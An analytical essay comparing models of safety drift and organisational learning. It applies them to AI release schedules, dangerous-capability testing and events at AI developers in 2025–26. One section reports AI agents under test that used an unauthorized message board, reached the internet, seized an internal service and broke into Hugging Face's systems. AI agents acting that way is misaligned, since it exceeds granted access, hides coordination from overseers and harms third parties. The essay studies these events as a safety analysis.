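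Lyneis and Madnick's solution was to staff the company as if everyone would follow every procedure. Incidents then fell and varied much less. The policy costs money, because each person completes fewer tasks. Its success follows partly from the model's assumptions that lack of time causes people to skip steps and that skipped steps cause incidents. The less obvious result is that ordinary variation in workload can easily erode safety without this policy.

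They also let the company improve its procedures after incidents. With low priority for safety, better procedures reduced incidents at first, so managers relaxed enforcement and people followed the procedures less. By month 36 the company had lost much of the benefit. With high priority for safety, it kept the benefit and had the fewest incidents of any run. The low-priority company gained more safety knowledge because it had more incidents to learn from, but it applied less of what it knew.

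In the low-priority company, drift and learning happen at once. For a time, the incident rate falls and the procedures improve while adherence to them declines. Someone who looked only at the incident rate would see learning and miss the drift that an audit of adherence would reveal.

The plotted runs with random workload all use the same pattern of demand. Another pattern might make the decline start earlier or later, so the twenty months before it started are not a useful estimate for a real company.

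### How small interruptions cause a collapse

*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) examined a much faster process, in which a series of minor problems, each of which people know how to solve, can end in disaster. In 1977, for example, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. Before the collision, the Dutch crew had dealt with several problems, none of them especially unusual: a diverted flight, a limit on their working hours, a narrow runway, drifting cloud and unclear radio messages.

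Rudolph and Repenning's model has one main stock, the interruptions that people have not yet resolved. Stress rises as these accumulate, and is defined as the rate at which people need to resolve interruptions divided by the rate at which they normally do. Moderate stress makes people work faster, but beyond a certain point they lose track, make mistakes and slow down. Psychologists call this inverted-U relationship between stress and performance the Yerkes–Dodson law.

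The numbers below are illustrative and show how a tipping point follows from such a curve.

| Interruptions waiting | Resolved per minute |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 13 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 25 | 10 |
| 30 | 7 |

If ten interruptions arrive each minute, a crew with a backlog of 10 keeps up. The tipping point is a backlog of 25. If a bad minute raises the backlog to 24, the crew still resolves slightly more than ten interruptions a minute and gradually recovers. At 26, it resolves fewer than ten, so the backlog grows, stress rises and the crew slows further.

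If arrivals rise to 12 a minute, the crew settles at about 13 interruptions waiting, but the tipping point falls to 20. This shrinks the crew's safety margin from 15 interruptions to about 7. The crew is also resolving more interruptions than before, which could easily be mistaken for learning.

In Rudolph and Repenning's simulations, the system recovered after a brief disturbance when the arrival rate of interruptions doubled for one minute, but it collapsed permanently when the rate rose by 120 percent for one minute. At a starting rate of ten interruptions a minute, which they used in later runs, the two increases differ by only two interruptions.

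Variation in arrivals alone can also push a crew past the tipping point. A simulated crew facing an average of ten arrivals a minute coped throughout when the standard deviation was one, but when it was two, the crew crossed the tipping point after about an hour and collapsed within minutes. Rudolph and Repenning then ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation. Average survival time fell steeply as variation increased. At the lowest level, some crews lasted only 78 minutes and others 15,000, so a long record without trouble was weak evidence of how close a particular crew was to collapse.

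Pausing to reflect can cause the collapse if too many interruptions are already waiting, because reflection takes time. Rudolph and Repenning therefore recommend questioning the rules when there is time to spare and following them without debate when there isn't. Their example is the fixed hour at which climbers on Everest must turn back, whether or not they have reached the summit. Shedding some of the work also helps. On one overloaded aircraft carrier, the crew sent a damaged plane to an airfield on land. It ran out of fuel and crashed after the pilots had ejected, but the other aircraft landed safely.

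The evidence for the curve is reasonably good for tasks that people must finish within minutes or a few hours. Rudolph and Repenning acknowledge that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find it. The model therefore fits a cockpit crew better than a safety team whose backlog grows over a year. It also assumes that people discover their errors immediately, which is rarely true of software. An organization could still have a tipping point over longer periods, but for a different reason, such as the time spent sorting the safety backlog in the earlier example.

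### The models compared

| Model | What erodes safety | Tipping point | Policy that helped | Link to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's diagram | Pressure for performance moves the accepted limit | Gradual approach to the boundary | Some approaches suggested | Matched Rasmussen's description |
| Westray mine | Lost production weakens commitment to safety | Yes, when losses are high | Shield safety from production pressure | Built from an inquiry, not fitted |
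| NASA technical authority | Complacency and lost credibility | Yes | Sustain the authority's resources and standing | Built from interviews and reports, not fitted |
| NASA exploration programme | Schedule pressure makes safety analyses late | Gradual in the reported runs | Finish safety analyses early | Staffing fitted, safety effects not |
| Generic workplace | Shortcuts become part of the staffing plan | Gradual | Staff for full adherence to procedures | Built from research, not fitted |
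| Interruptions | Stress slows people down | Yes | Fixed rules, and less work | Built from cases and psychology, not fitted |

### What a matching curve proves

The models of Westray, the technical authority and the interrupted crew can all produce a long period of apparent control followed by rapid collapse. The cause is unfilled coal orders in the Westray model, an office's reputation in the technical authority model, and stress in the crew model. An investigator who saw only this pattern could not tell which explanation was right.

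Even an exact match between a model and the data does not establish the cause. In the first illustration, the safety margin fell from 50 to 23 in five years because people kept moving the accepted limit. Suppose instead that the limit never moved, but 40 units of the margin came from equipment whose contribution shrank by a fifth each year because nobody repaired it. The margin would follow exactly the same path, so no statistical test on that path could separate the two explanations.

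They diverge as soon as someone intervenes. After five years, managers could either freeze the accepted limit or pay for enough repairs to stop further wear.

| Policy from year 5 | Margin in year 10 if the limit was moving | Margin in year 10 if equipment was wearing out |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 14 | 14 |
| Freeze the accepted limit | 23 | 14 |
| Pay for repairs | 14 | 23 |

A good match supports a mechanism by showing that it could have produced the pattern, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms. A model that can't produce the pattern is doubtful. To choose between two mechanisms that both fit, an investigator would need a second kind of record, such as the limits that managers approved each year or the hours people spent on repairs.

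More accident data won't settle the matter either. A coal-mine model in *Investigation of Unsafe Acts Influence Law Based on System Dynamics Simulation* uses data on the causes of 84 accidents in which coal and gas burst into a mine, far more cases than Cooke had. But like most case studies of drift, these data leave out the mines that had no accidents.

Modellers can fairly reply that they build these models to compare policies, not to prove what caused a disaster. Cooke presents his as a way to get safety experts discussing the causes, and Lyneis and Madnick hope that managers will use theirs to understand the trade-off between productivity and safety. A model can be wrong in many details and still be useful for comparing policies, provided that it ranks them correctly. For example, a manager can learn from a mine model that pushing harder for coal can reduce output, even if the model can't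 predict when the mine will explode.

The ranking also depends on the mechanism, as the last table shows. A policy deserves more confidence if it works in models with different structures. Protecting safety work from production pressure comes close to meeting this standard, since it helps in the models of Westray, the NASA exploration programme and the generic workplace. But these models are not independent. Cooke adapted the order and staffing parts of his model from Sterman's textbook, Lyneis and Madnick used a task structure very similar to Sterman's, and Dulac and colleagues drew partly on Marais and Leveson's loops. All three models also assume that production pressure harms safety. Their agreement shows that the policy follows from a widely shared view of organizations, which may well be correct.

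The models lead to different advice about learning. In Lyneis and Madnick's diagram, learning from an incident takes none of the workers' time, so more learning is nearly always good. Rudolph and Repenning include that time, and in their model reflection becomes dangerous for an overloaded crew. Both could be right about different situations, but a manager with a growing backlog would have to know which situation she was in.

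The best way to check a policy ranking is to try the policy, as Du Pont did with its maintenance programme. Du Pont's comparison between plants was imperfect, but it is better evidence for a policy than simulations alone from any of these safety models.

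## A worked model of release interval and unfinished safety work

The simulations of mines, shuttles and cockpits leave out the release interval, the time between one model release and the next. A small model can show how this interval affects the backlog of unfinished safety work. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, so the results show how the quantities are related but don't estimate any real company's backlog.

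### The interval at which the backlog starts to grow

Suppose a company releases a new AI model every *T* weeks. Some safety findings come with every release, however little has changed, because testers have to check the whole model again. Call their number *f*₀. Other findings come from the changes themselves, at a rate of *k* for each week of development. The safety team resolves *c* findings a week. From one release to the next,

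change in backlog = *f*₀ + *kT* − *cT*

The backlog stays level when this change is zero, which happens at an interval of

*T*∗ = *f*₀ / (*c* − *k*)

If each release produces 12 findings plus one for each week of development, and the team resolves three a week, *T*∗ is 12 / (3 − 1), or six weeks. At shorter intervals the backlog grows.

| Release interval | New findings per release | Findings the team can resolve per release | Backlog after a year |
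|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 4 weeks | 16 | 12 | 52 |
| 2 weeks | 14 | 6 | 208 |

At four weeks the backlog gains four findings per release, or 52 after 13 releases. Over the year this schedule produces 208 findings, twice the 104 produced at twelve weeks. But each release brings only 16 findings, compared with 24 at twelve weeks, so someone who compared the test reports release by release would conclude that the faster schedule produced cleaner models.

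Six weeks is the shortest interval the team can sustain, but it leaves no spare capacity. If one release brings ten extra findings, those ten stay in the backlog indefinitely. At twelve weeks, the team has a third of its capacity to spare and can absorb 12 extra findings before the next release.

### A limit that moves with each release

The model now adds a rule that no release may go out with more than ten open findings. Managers can grant an exception of up to 35 percent over the limit, and the number of open findings they ship with becomes the new limit. This is the simplest form of normalization of deviance. With a release every four weeks, the year goes as follows.

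| Release | Open findings | Limit at the time | Amount over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | None |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 20% |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 8 | 32 | 28 | 14.3% |
| 13 | 52 | 48 | 8.3% |

No exception exceeds 33.3 percent, so managers never break the rule. Yet after a year they accept 52 open findings, more than five times the original limit. After the fourth release, the exceptions shrink in percentage terms because each release adds the same four findings to a larger backlog, so a committee that tracked the size of exceptions would think discipline was improving.

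If the limit had stayed at ten with no exceptions, the third release would have had to wait a week while the team cleared two more findings. From then on, each cycle would start at the limit and the team would need six weeks to get back to it. With a fixed limit, the company therefore ends up releasing at the sustainable interval even if nobody has calculated it.

The original limit might have been too strict, and a company that raised it could be learning. But if engineers had shown that most of the 52 findings were harmless, they could have closed those findings, and the company would not have needed to raise the limit.

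### Harm that takes 24 weeks to appear

Suppose an unresolved finding causes harm that nobody sees until 24 weeks after the release. In that time, two more releases go out with a twelve-week interval, four with a six-week interval, and six with a four-week interval.

On the four-week schedule, managers grant the first exception for the third release, which ships in week 12 with 12 open findings. Its harm appears in week 36, when the ninth release ships with 36 open findings. By then managers have granted six more exceptions, each of which looked justified because no harm had yet appeared.

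### When the backlog slows the team down

So far the team resolves three findings a week however many are waiting. But a long backlog takes time to manage, as in the first example of a safety team. Suppose each open finding reduces the team's output by 0.02 a week:

*c* = 3 − 0.02*B*

where *B* is the backlog. At a twelve-week interval, if the findings arrive evenly, two come in each week. The weekly change in the backlog is then 2 − (3 − 0.02*B*), or 0.02*B* − 1, which is zero at a backlog of 50. Below 50 the team recovers, and above 50 the backlog runs away.

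The backlog grows slowly when it is just above the tipping point. A backlog of 51 grows to just under 53 in a year, which a manager could mistake for stability. A backlog of 60 takes about 80 weeks to reach 100.

The tipping point also depends on the interval. It is 75 at 24 weeks, 50 at twelve and 25 at eight. At six weeks, which was sustainable before, it is zero, so any backlog will grow. Here, hiring has a larger effect than lengthening the interval. Enough staff to resolve one more finding a week would raise the tipping point at twelve weeks from 50 to 100, while doubling the interval to 24 weeks raises it only to 75.

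On the four-week schedule, the backlog now reaches about 90 after a year instead of 52. It passes 50 in week 35. If managers return to a twelve-week schedule after that point, the backlog keeps growing, even though that schedule was manageable at the start. If they stay on the four-week schedule, the backlog passes 100 by about week 56. Even stopping releases entirely would not clear it then, as long as development continued to produce one finding a week.

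The first release to exceed ten open findings still ships in week 12, so its harm appears in week 36, a week too late for the old schedule to be enough. The gap is this small only because of the numbers chosen. With other numbers, the warning could arrive months earlier or months too late. A company would need to know both delays to tell which case it was in.

### The case for small, frequent releases

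Many software engineers would reject the advice drawn from this model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told its users that "small, frequent releases improve quality". A release with few changes is easier to test, and when something breaks, engineers have fewer places to look and less to undo. Developers are also less tempted to rush in unfinished work if the next release is only weeks away.

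This argument holds in the model when *f*₀ is close to zero, for instance because automated tests do nearly all the checking. If each release adds only 0.2 findings of its own, *T*∗ is a tenth of a week, less than a day. The backlog then depends not on the release interval but only on whether the team resolves findings faster than development creates them.

If *k* doesn't exceed *c*, a longer release interval makes the backlog grow more slowly but can't stop it. When the two are equal, the team spends all its time on findings from new changes and never clears the 12 that come with each release. To stop the growth, the company has to make fewer changes or resolve more findings.

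The simple model is also unfair to small batches in one respect. It assumes that twice as many changes bring twice as many findings, whereas changes can interfere with one another, and doubling their number roughly quadruples the pairs that might clash. To allow for this, add 0.05*T*² findings to each release and keep *c* at three. Weekly arrivals become

12/*T* + 1 + 0.05*T*

The team now falls behind if the release interval is shorter than about 7 weeks or longer than about 33, and work arrives most slowly at about 15 weeks. If automation cuts *f*₀ from 12 to 1, the best interval falls to about four and a half weeks and the team can keep up with releases every few days.

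The disagreement is therefore mostly about *f*₀. A patch to a web browser may need few new checks, while a newly trained AI model could behave differently almost anywhere. Anyone who applies the small-batch argument to AI has to show that the work of checking each new model is small or can be reduced.

### What happened when Firefox sped up

Mozilla began releasing Firefox every six weeks in 2011, after spending more than a year developing the previous version. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared versions from before and after the switch. According to the summary of their results in *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017), short cycles did not bring significantly more bugs, and developers fixed post-release bugs faster, but users ran into bugs sooner after starting the program.

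The blog post *Rapid releases and crashes* reports 1.8 crashes per 100 active daily users for Firefox 3.6, 1.6 for Firefox 4, 1.4 for Firefox 5, the first on the new schedule, and 1.6 for Firefox 6. These figures show no sign of a collapse in quality, but Robert Kaiser, whose explanation of them the post cites, warned in a comment that they were shaky because they mix many causes, including malware.

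One reason may be that each release had more time for repairs than the six-week interval suggests. Each version spent 12 weeks in stabilization, when developers fixed problems and added nothing new. With a release every six weeks, two versions must have been in stabilization at any time. An AI developer could overlap its releases in the same way. That would give testers more weeks for each model, but it would not reduce the number of findings that arrive each week or add people to resolve them.

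Faster releases had a drawback that crash counts don't measure. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) compares 72,114 Firefox issue reports and shows that developers fixed issues faster after the switch but took longer to integrate the fixes into a release. da Costa, Treude and colleagues (2017) put the extra wait at a median of 54 percent, or 57 days. A backlog that counts a finding as resolved once an engineer has written the fix would have improved over this period while users waited longer. A safety finding should therefore stay in the backlog until the fix reaches the people at risk.

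Some evidence also suggested a growing backlog. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mantyla, Khomh and colleagues, 2013), a study of Firefox testing, cites earlier evidence that rapid releases fix a smaller share of reported bugs. A team can fix bugs faster and still fix a smaller share of them if it deals quickly with urgent problems and leaves the rest. In August 2011, about 2,600 Firefox bugs had gone untouched since Firefox 4 came out five months earlier, and some critics blamed the new release schedule. But the schedule had barely begun, and a single count can't show whether the backlog was rising.

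Results from other projects are mixed. When the programming tool Eclipse went from yearly to quarterly releases, developers sorted and fixed bugs faster. Among 50 popular games on the Steam platform, those with rapid releases had a higher proportion of urgent patches. Haste could have caused more faults, or studios with a rapid schedule could simply have found it easier to release patches.

The Firefox studies are good evidence against the claim that shorter intervals always damage quality, but weaker evidence about dangerous AI capabilities. Mozilla changed its whole process along with the interval, so nobody can separate the two effects, and a crash is about the most visible fault a program can have.

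### Releases that share staff and code

When releases overlap, problems in one can affect the others. *Dynamics of concurrent software development* (Rahmandad and Weiss, 2009) draws on two case studies to simulate a company that works on several releases at once. The releases compete for the same people, who also have to support customers. They share a code base, so a flaw in one release can carry over into the next. The success of early releases also determines how much money later ones get.

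A fault in one release can therefore take testers away from the next. This is the firefighting loop again, and it is a plausible source of the 0.02*B* term in the worked model. Rahmandad and Weiss also found tipping dynamics, and compared ways to divide staff between releases. Their model and the worked one share the assumption that old and new work draw on the same people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A company could test the assumption by giving the safety backlog its own staff that managers could not move to a late release.

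### Teams that are both fast and stable

The broadest evidence for small batches comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys software professionals. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025. It separates throughput (how often and how quickly teams deliver changes) from instability (how often a delivery needs urgent repair or unplanned rework).

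DORA sorted the respondents' teams into seven groups. Two groups, with 40 percent of respondents, had above-average throughput and low instability, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. It also cites a highly unstable group as proof that speed without stability is dangerous, although it describes that group's throughput as low. Another 15 percent of respondents were on stable, fairly slow teams.

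A survey like this can show that fast teams are often stable, but not what happens when a given team speeds up. For example, a team with good automated tests might get two findings per release plus one per week, and be able to resolve five a week. Its *T*∗ is half a week, so it can release weekly without a backlog. Another team has the original numbers, with a *T*∗ of six weeks, and releases every four. The team that releases more often would look safer in the survey. But either team would build up a backlog if its release interval were shorter than its own *T*∗, and the slower team would not become safer by copying the faster one's schedule without its tests.

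The results on AI are closer to a test of acceleration. In its 2024 research, DORA estimated that each 25 percent increase in AI adoption came with 1.5 percent less throughput and 7.2 percent more instability. In 2025, AI adoption came with more throughput, but still with more instability. DORA also checked whether AI adoption made instability less harmful, as it might if AI helped teams repair faults almost at once, and found no evidence that it did. These results compare people who answered a survey at one time, and DORA warns against treating them as proven effects.

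Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve first, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second". He expects teams to grow out of the instability. That would be learning, but confirming it would take a later survey in which instability falls. DORA's next report, published in May 2026, is about the return on investment from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), it describes productivity dipping for one to three months before output climbs, and warns that AI magnifies the problems of poorly run organizations.

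DORA's findings support small batches among teams that use AI. Where teams made smaller commits, put fewer changes in each release and gave people shorter tasks, AI adoption came with a larger gain in product performance and less friction at work, though individuals reported a slightly smaller gain in their own effectiveness. DORA suspects that AI raises instability partly because it produces large batches of code, which are harder to review.

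In the worked model, AI that speeds up coding raises *k*. If it doubles the weekly changes and findings rise in proportion, *k* goes from 1 to 2 and *T*∗ from six weeks to twelve. A company that was safely releasing every eight weeks would start to accumulate a backlog without changing its schedule. To keep *T*∗ at six weeks, it would have to resolve four findings a week instead of three. If AI tripled the changes and the team stayed the same, no interval would be long enough to prevent a backlog.

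Spotify has reported a change on this scale. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month and reviewed its quality controls as a result. It changed its testing, its monitoring, its ability to undo releases and the way it prioritizes work. This is how a learning organization should respond to a higher inflow, though only a count of unresolved problems would show whether the response was large enough.

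*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on CircleCI data from more than 22 million automated workflows in August 2026. It reports that the success rate for builds of the main code had recovered from a five-year low. But the number of workflows active each day on feature branches, where developers keep work they have not yet merged, had risen 40 percent since the first quarter, and most teams were not delivering any faster. CircleCI sells tools for building and testing software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Daily activity also measures a flow, so the buildup of unfinished work is an inference. If that inference is right, teams were accumulating unfinished work even as they got better at repairing what they shipped.

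### When tests fall behind the models

The worked model assumes that testers discover every finding as soon as a release introduces it. Real tests can miss a dangerous capability for several releases. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents an early formal model of this delay.

The model measures danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the examples. The true danger of the newest AI system is hidden and rises over time. Each level has a test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect danger at that level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. Because the model allows no false alarms, the estimate can be too low but never too high.

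Suppose the company wants to know when its systems pass level 5. The probability that it still doesn't know when the true level is *y* is

P(not detected) = exp(−total sensitivity between level 5 and level *y*)

For a constant sensitivity *r*, the total is *r*(*y* − 5). Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Their results correspond to sensitivities of about 2 and 0.5. If danger rises by one level per time step, the stronger tests detect the crossing after half a step on average and the weaker ones after one and a half. By level 10, there is still a chance of just under 10 percent that the weaker tests have missed it.

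Next they suppose that evaluators run out of resources to build tests for higher levels, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 beyond level 6. For the weaker tests, total sensitivity from level 5 to level 10 is now 0.5 for the first level plus 0.1 for each of the other four, or 0.9. The chance of missing the crossing is exp(−0.9), about 40 percent. For the stronger tests it is about 10 percent.

| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing | Average delay when detected |
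|---|---|---|
| Weaker, constant sensitivity | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Weaker, fading after level 6 | About 40% | 1.27 steps |
| Stronger, fading after level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |

The average detection delay is shorter with the weaker tests. It counts only the crossings that the tests detect, and once sensitivity fades, about two-thirds of those are detected within the first step, compared with a little over 40 percent before. A company that judged its testing by how quickly it caught past problems would see an improvement while missing far more of them.

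Bova and colleagues expect competition to cause this fading, because earlier models of technology races predict that companies will cut safety work to be first. They simulate a company that invests heavily in new tests at the start and then less and less. For a while the early tests keep the estimate accurate, and the error shrinks. Then the systems move beyond the levels those tests cover, the estimate falls far behind, and the company becomes very unlikely to detect the crossing. The simulation shows that if AI companies cut their testing, the consequences can stay hidden for some time. It isn't evidence that they do cut it, since the decline in investment is an input.

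The 2024 model is also relevant to small batches. If systems improve in a few large jumps, evaluators get few measurements of how danger rises with capability and are more likely to be surprised. Bova and colleagues suggest that when danger is approaching the threshold, governments consider requiring developers to scale up in increments, to allow time for testing. But small steps in capability are different from short intervals. Small steps give a company many measurements, but it has enough time to build the next tests only if it takes those steps slowly.

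Bova and colleagues acknowledge how far their model is from practice. Real tests do raise false alarms, and some dangers come from a combination of abilities that a single scale can't represent. They also found it hard to estimate the sensitivity of any real evaluation. They looked at published tests by the evaluators METR and Apollo Research but left a full case study to later work.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to test both at the dangerous level and within a margin of it, so that they can see when a model is approaching it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they set a safety buffer, measured in computing power or months, and decide which test results would show that a model is still that far from the threshold.

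The 2024 model can show how much such a buffer helps. Suppose the alarm is at level 5 and real danger begins at 6.5. If the tests have a sensitivity of 2, the chance of detecting that level 5 has been crossed before reaching 6.5 is 1 − exp(−3), or 95 percent. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it is only 53 percent. To make up for the lower sensitivity, the buffer would have to be six levels wide, which is more than the scale has left above level 5.

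A buffer measured in months can also fail when progress speeds up. If a company sets its alarm three months before the threshold and tests every two months, it should have at least one month to react. If the rate of progress then triples, its models cover the same distance in one month and can cross the threshold between two tests.

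## AI developers in 2025 and 2026: drift or learning?

A company whose safety work is falling behind can look a lot like one that is learning fast, because either may rewrite its rules, reorganize its safety staff and become stricter after an incident. The leading AI developers did all of this in 2026, mostly in public, so both interpretations can be applied to the same dated events.

### Four mechanisms and a test

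Barkett and colleagues make the most detailed case for drift, finding four mechanisms from older disasters at work in AI development. Under production pressure, safety work comes to seem like an obstacle, and people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous. False assurance means treating each release without a disaster as proof that the tests are good enough. Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term, keeps safety researchers' knowledge from reaching the people who make decisions. Independent oversight also erodes, as it did before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, when Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

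The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for the claim that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies, but three date from 2018 or earlier, so they can't describe how today's companies decide on releases. "Erosion" is also an odd word for oversight that barely existed. AI developers have written and enforced their own safety policies from the start, so this weakness is not a decline from stronger oversight.

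The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a similar argument about AI products in a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Companies build products that act on language model output, even though it is unreliable and attackers can manipulate it. They take the absence of a successful attack as a sign that the product is secure, much as NASA took its 24 safe flights as a sign that the shuttle was safe. This is normalization in Vaughan's sense, though, only if a company once held such products to a stricter standard and relaxed it.

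Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun". They write that departures of safety researchers and revisions of safety policies fit normalization, but also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions. To separate the two, they propose using the timing check described earlier to see whether rules change after new safety information or after competitive events. They also predict that normalization would make the rules more permissive and entrench clauses that let a company adjust to its competitors, while learning would refine or strengthen the thresholds.

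Combining timing with direction gives four cases.

| | After new safety information | After a competitor's move |
|---|---|---|
| Rules get stricter | Learning | Competition over safety |
| Rules get looser | Learning, if the information shows that the old rule was too strict | Normalization |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends the case at the top right in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls it a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, a competitor's move can also make rules stricter.

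The date of a rule change is weak evidence that a competitor's release prompted it, because releases are so frequent. If competitors made one important release a month on average, at random times, 63 percent of a company's rule changes would come within a month after a release even if the company ignored its competitors. The direction of a change and the company's stated reason for it therefore have to count for more than its date.

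### What OpenAI's staff knew before the July incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later described what its staff had seen and done beforehand, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
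|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have | Testing and training went on |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They repaired it, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
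| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, more than six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the decision to let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats both as missed warnings. OpenAI partly agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and used "should" instead of "could" in a shorter account published the same day.

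Structural secrecy describes these weeks well. By the end of June, an internal team and the on-call responders had both found the message board. Yet the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know it existed or understand what it meant. The staff had learned something about their software but not about the agents. The leaders fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

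Production pressure is harder to find. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch date depended on it. The company might still have wanted the test results quickly, but it has given no reason for the June 27 decision. Staff may have thought the agents' behaviour was harmless because it had been harmless before, which would be normalization. They may also have just misjudged one alert late in the month.

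A broader outside investigation could have settled this. But OpenAI asked the evaluators METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That period covers most of the attack but not the sighting in May, the decision in June or the repair in July. The public has only OpenAI's own account of those events.

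The incident slightly favours drift over learning. In about six weeks, staff received three signs that something was wrong, and each time the testing continued or soon resumed. But drift is a change over time, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how its staff handled such alerts in 2024 or 2025. It would be drift if, for example, they used to stop half of the runs that set off an alert and stopped only a tenth by 2026, but not if they had always let such runs continue and only the models had changed.

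### What staff say about pressure

Barkett and colleagues suggest using the public statements of people who left AI companies as evidence. They name three former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, and report that several such accounts describe standards eroding as one release after another passed without visible harm. Vaughan found much the same at NASA. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), Leike has since repeated his criticism to the Financial Times, saying that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products".

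In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation of OpenAI. Tech Brew says it builds a case that the company systematically abandoned its founding commitment to safety as it grew. The magazine relied on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI.

These witnesses know the company well, but they are not a fair sample. People who resign over safety are those most worried about it, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor. A colleague who thought the standards were fine would have had little reason to make a statement.

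Current employees have also spoken, which partly answers this objection. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Executives who felt free to slow down on their own would have less need to ask a government for help, so the letter is good evidence that competitive pressure is real. It doesn't show whether the companies are drifting or learning, since an organization can resist heavy pressure.

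### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided the team's work by subject among senior staff.

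The case against the change is that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. According to TNW, Preparedness is the third safety team OpenAI has dismantled, after superalignment and AGI readiness. Its head, Dylan Scandinaro, led the team for about five months before moving to work on the risks of self-improving AI. The change also goes against the Columbia investigators' advice to keep technical authority separate from schedule and cost.

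The case for placing risk specialists with engineers is that they may see a problem sooner, whereas people can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them. A failure to pass on what people had seen was a large part of what went wrong in May and June. OpenAI also kept its Safety Advisory Group, which still assesses models and oversees the company's rules on dangerous capabilities.

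The timing test is inconclusive here. The reorganization followed a serious incident, which is consistent with learning, but it also came before an expected stock market listing, while management was cutting costs and distractions. Whether the specialists can still stop a model matters more. In early August, they or someone else at OpenAI slowed one down, so the reorganization had at least not removed that power. But one decision made under intense public attention is weak evidence, and the reorganization does not yet show whether OpenAI is drifting or learning.

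### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. The original 2023 version, quoted by PC Gamer, implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

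Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of experience, writing that in more than two years it had "learned a great deal about its benefits and its shortcomings". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

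By the standard of Barkett and colleagues, this is the clearest evidence of drift in the record. The company loosened a rule and gave competition as a reason. Companies have little to gain from inventing that reason, so it is more believable than a claim of learning. The change also fails the test that the O-ring decisions partly passed, because a competitor's speed is not evidence of whether the old rule was right.

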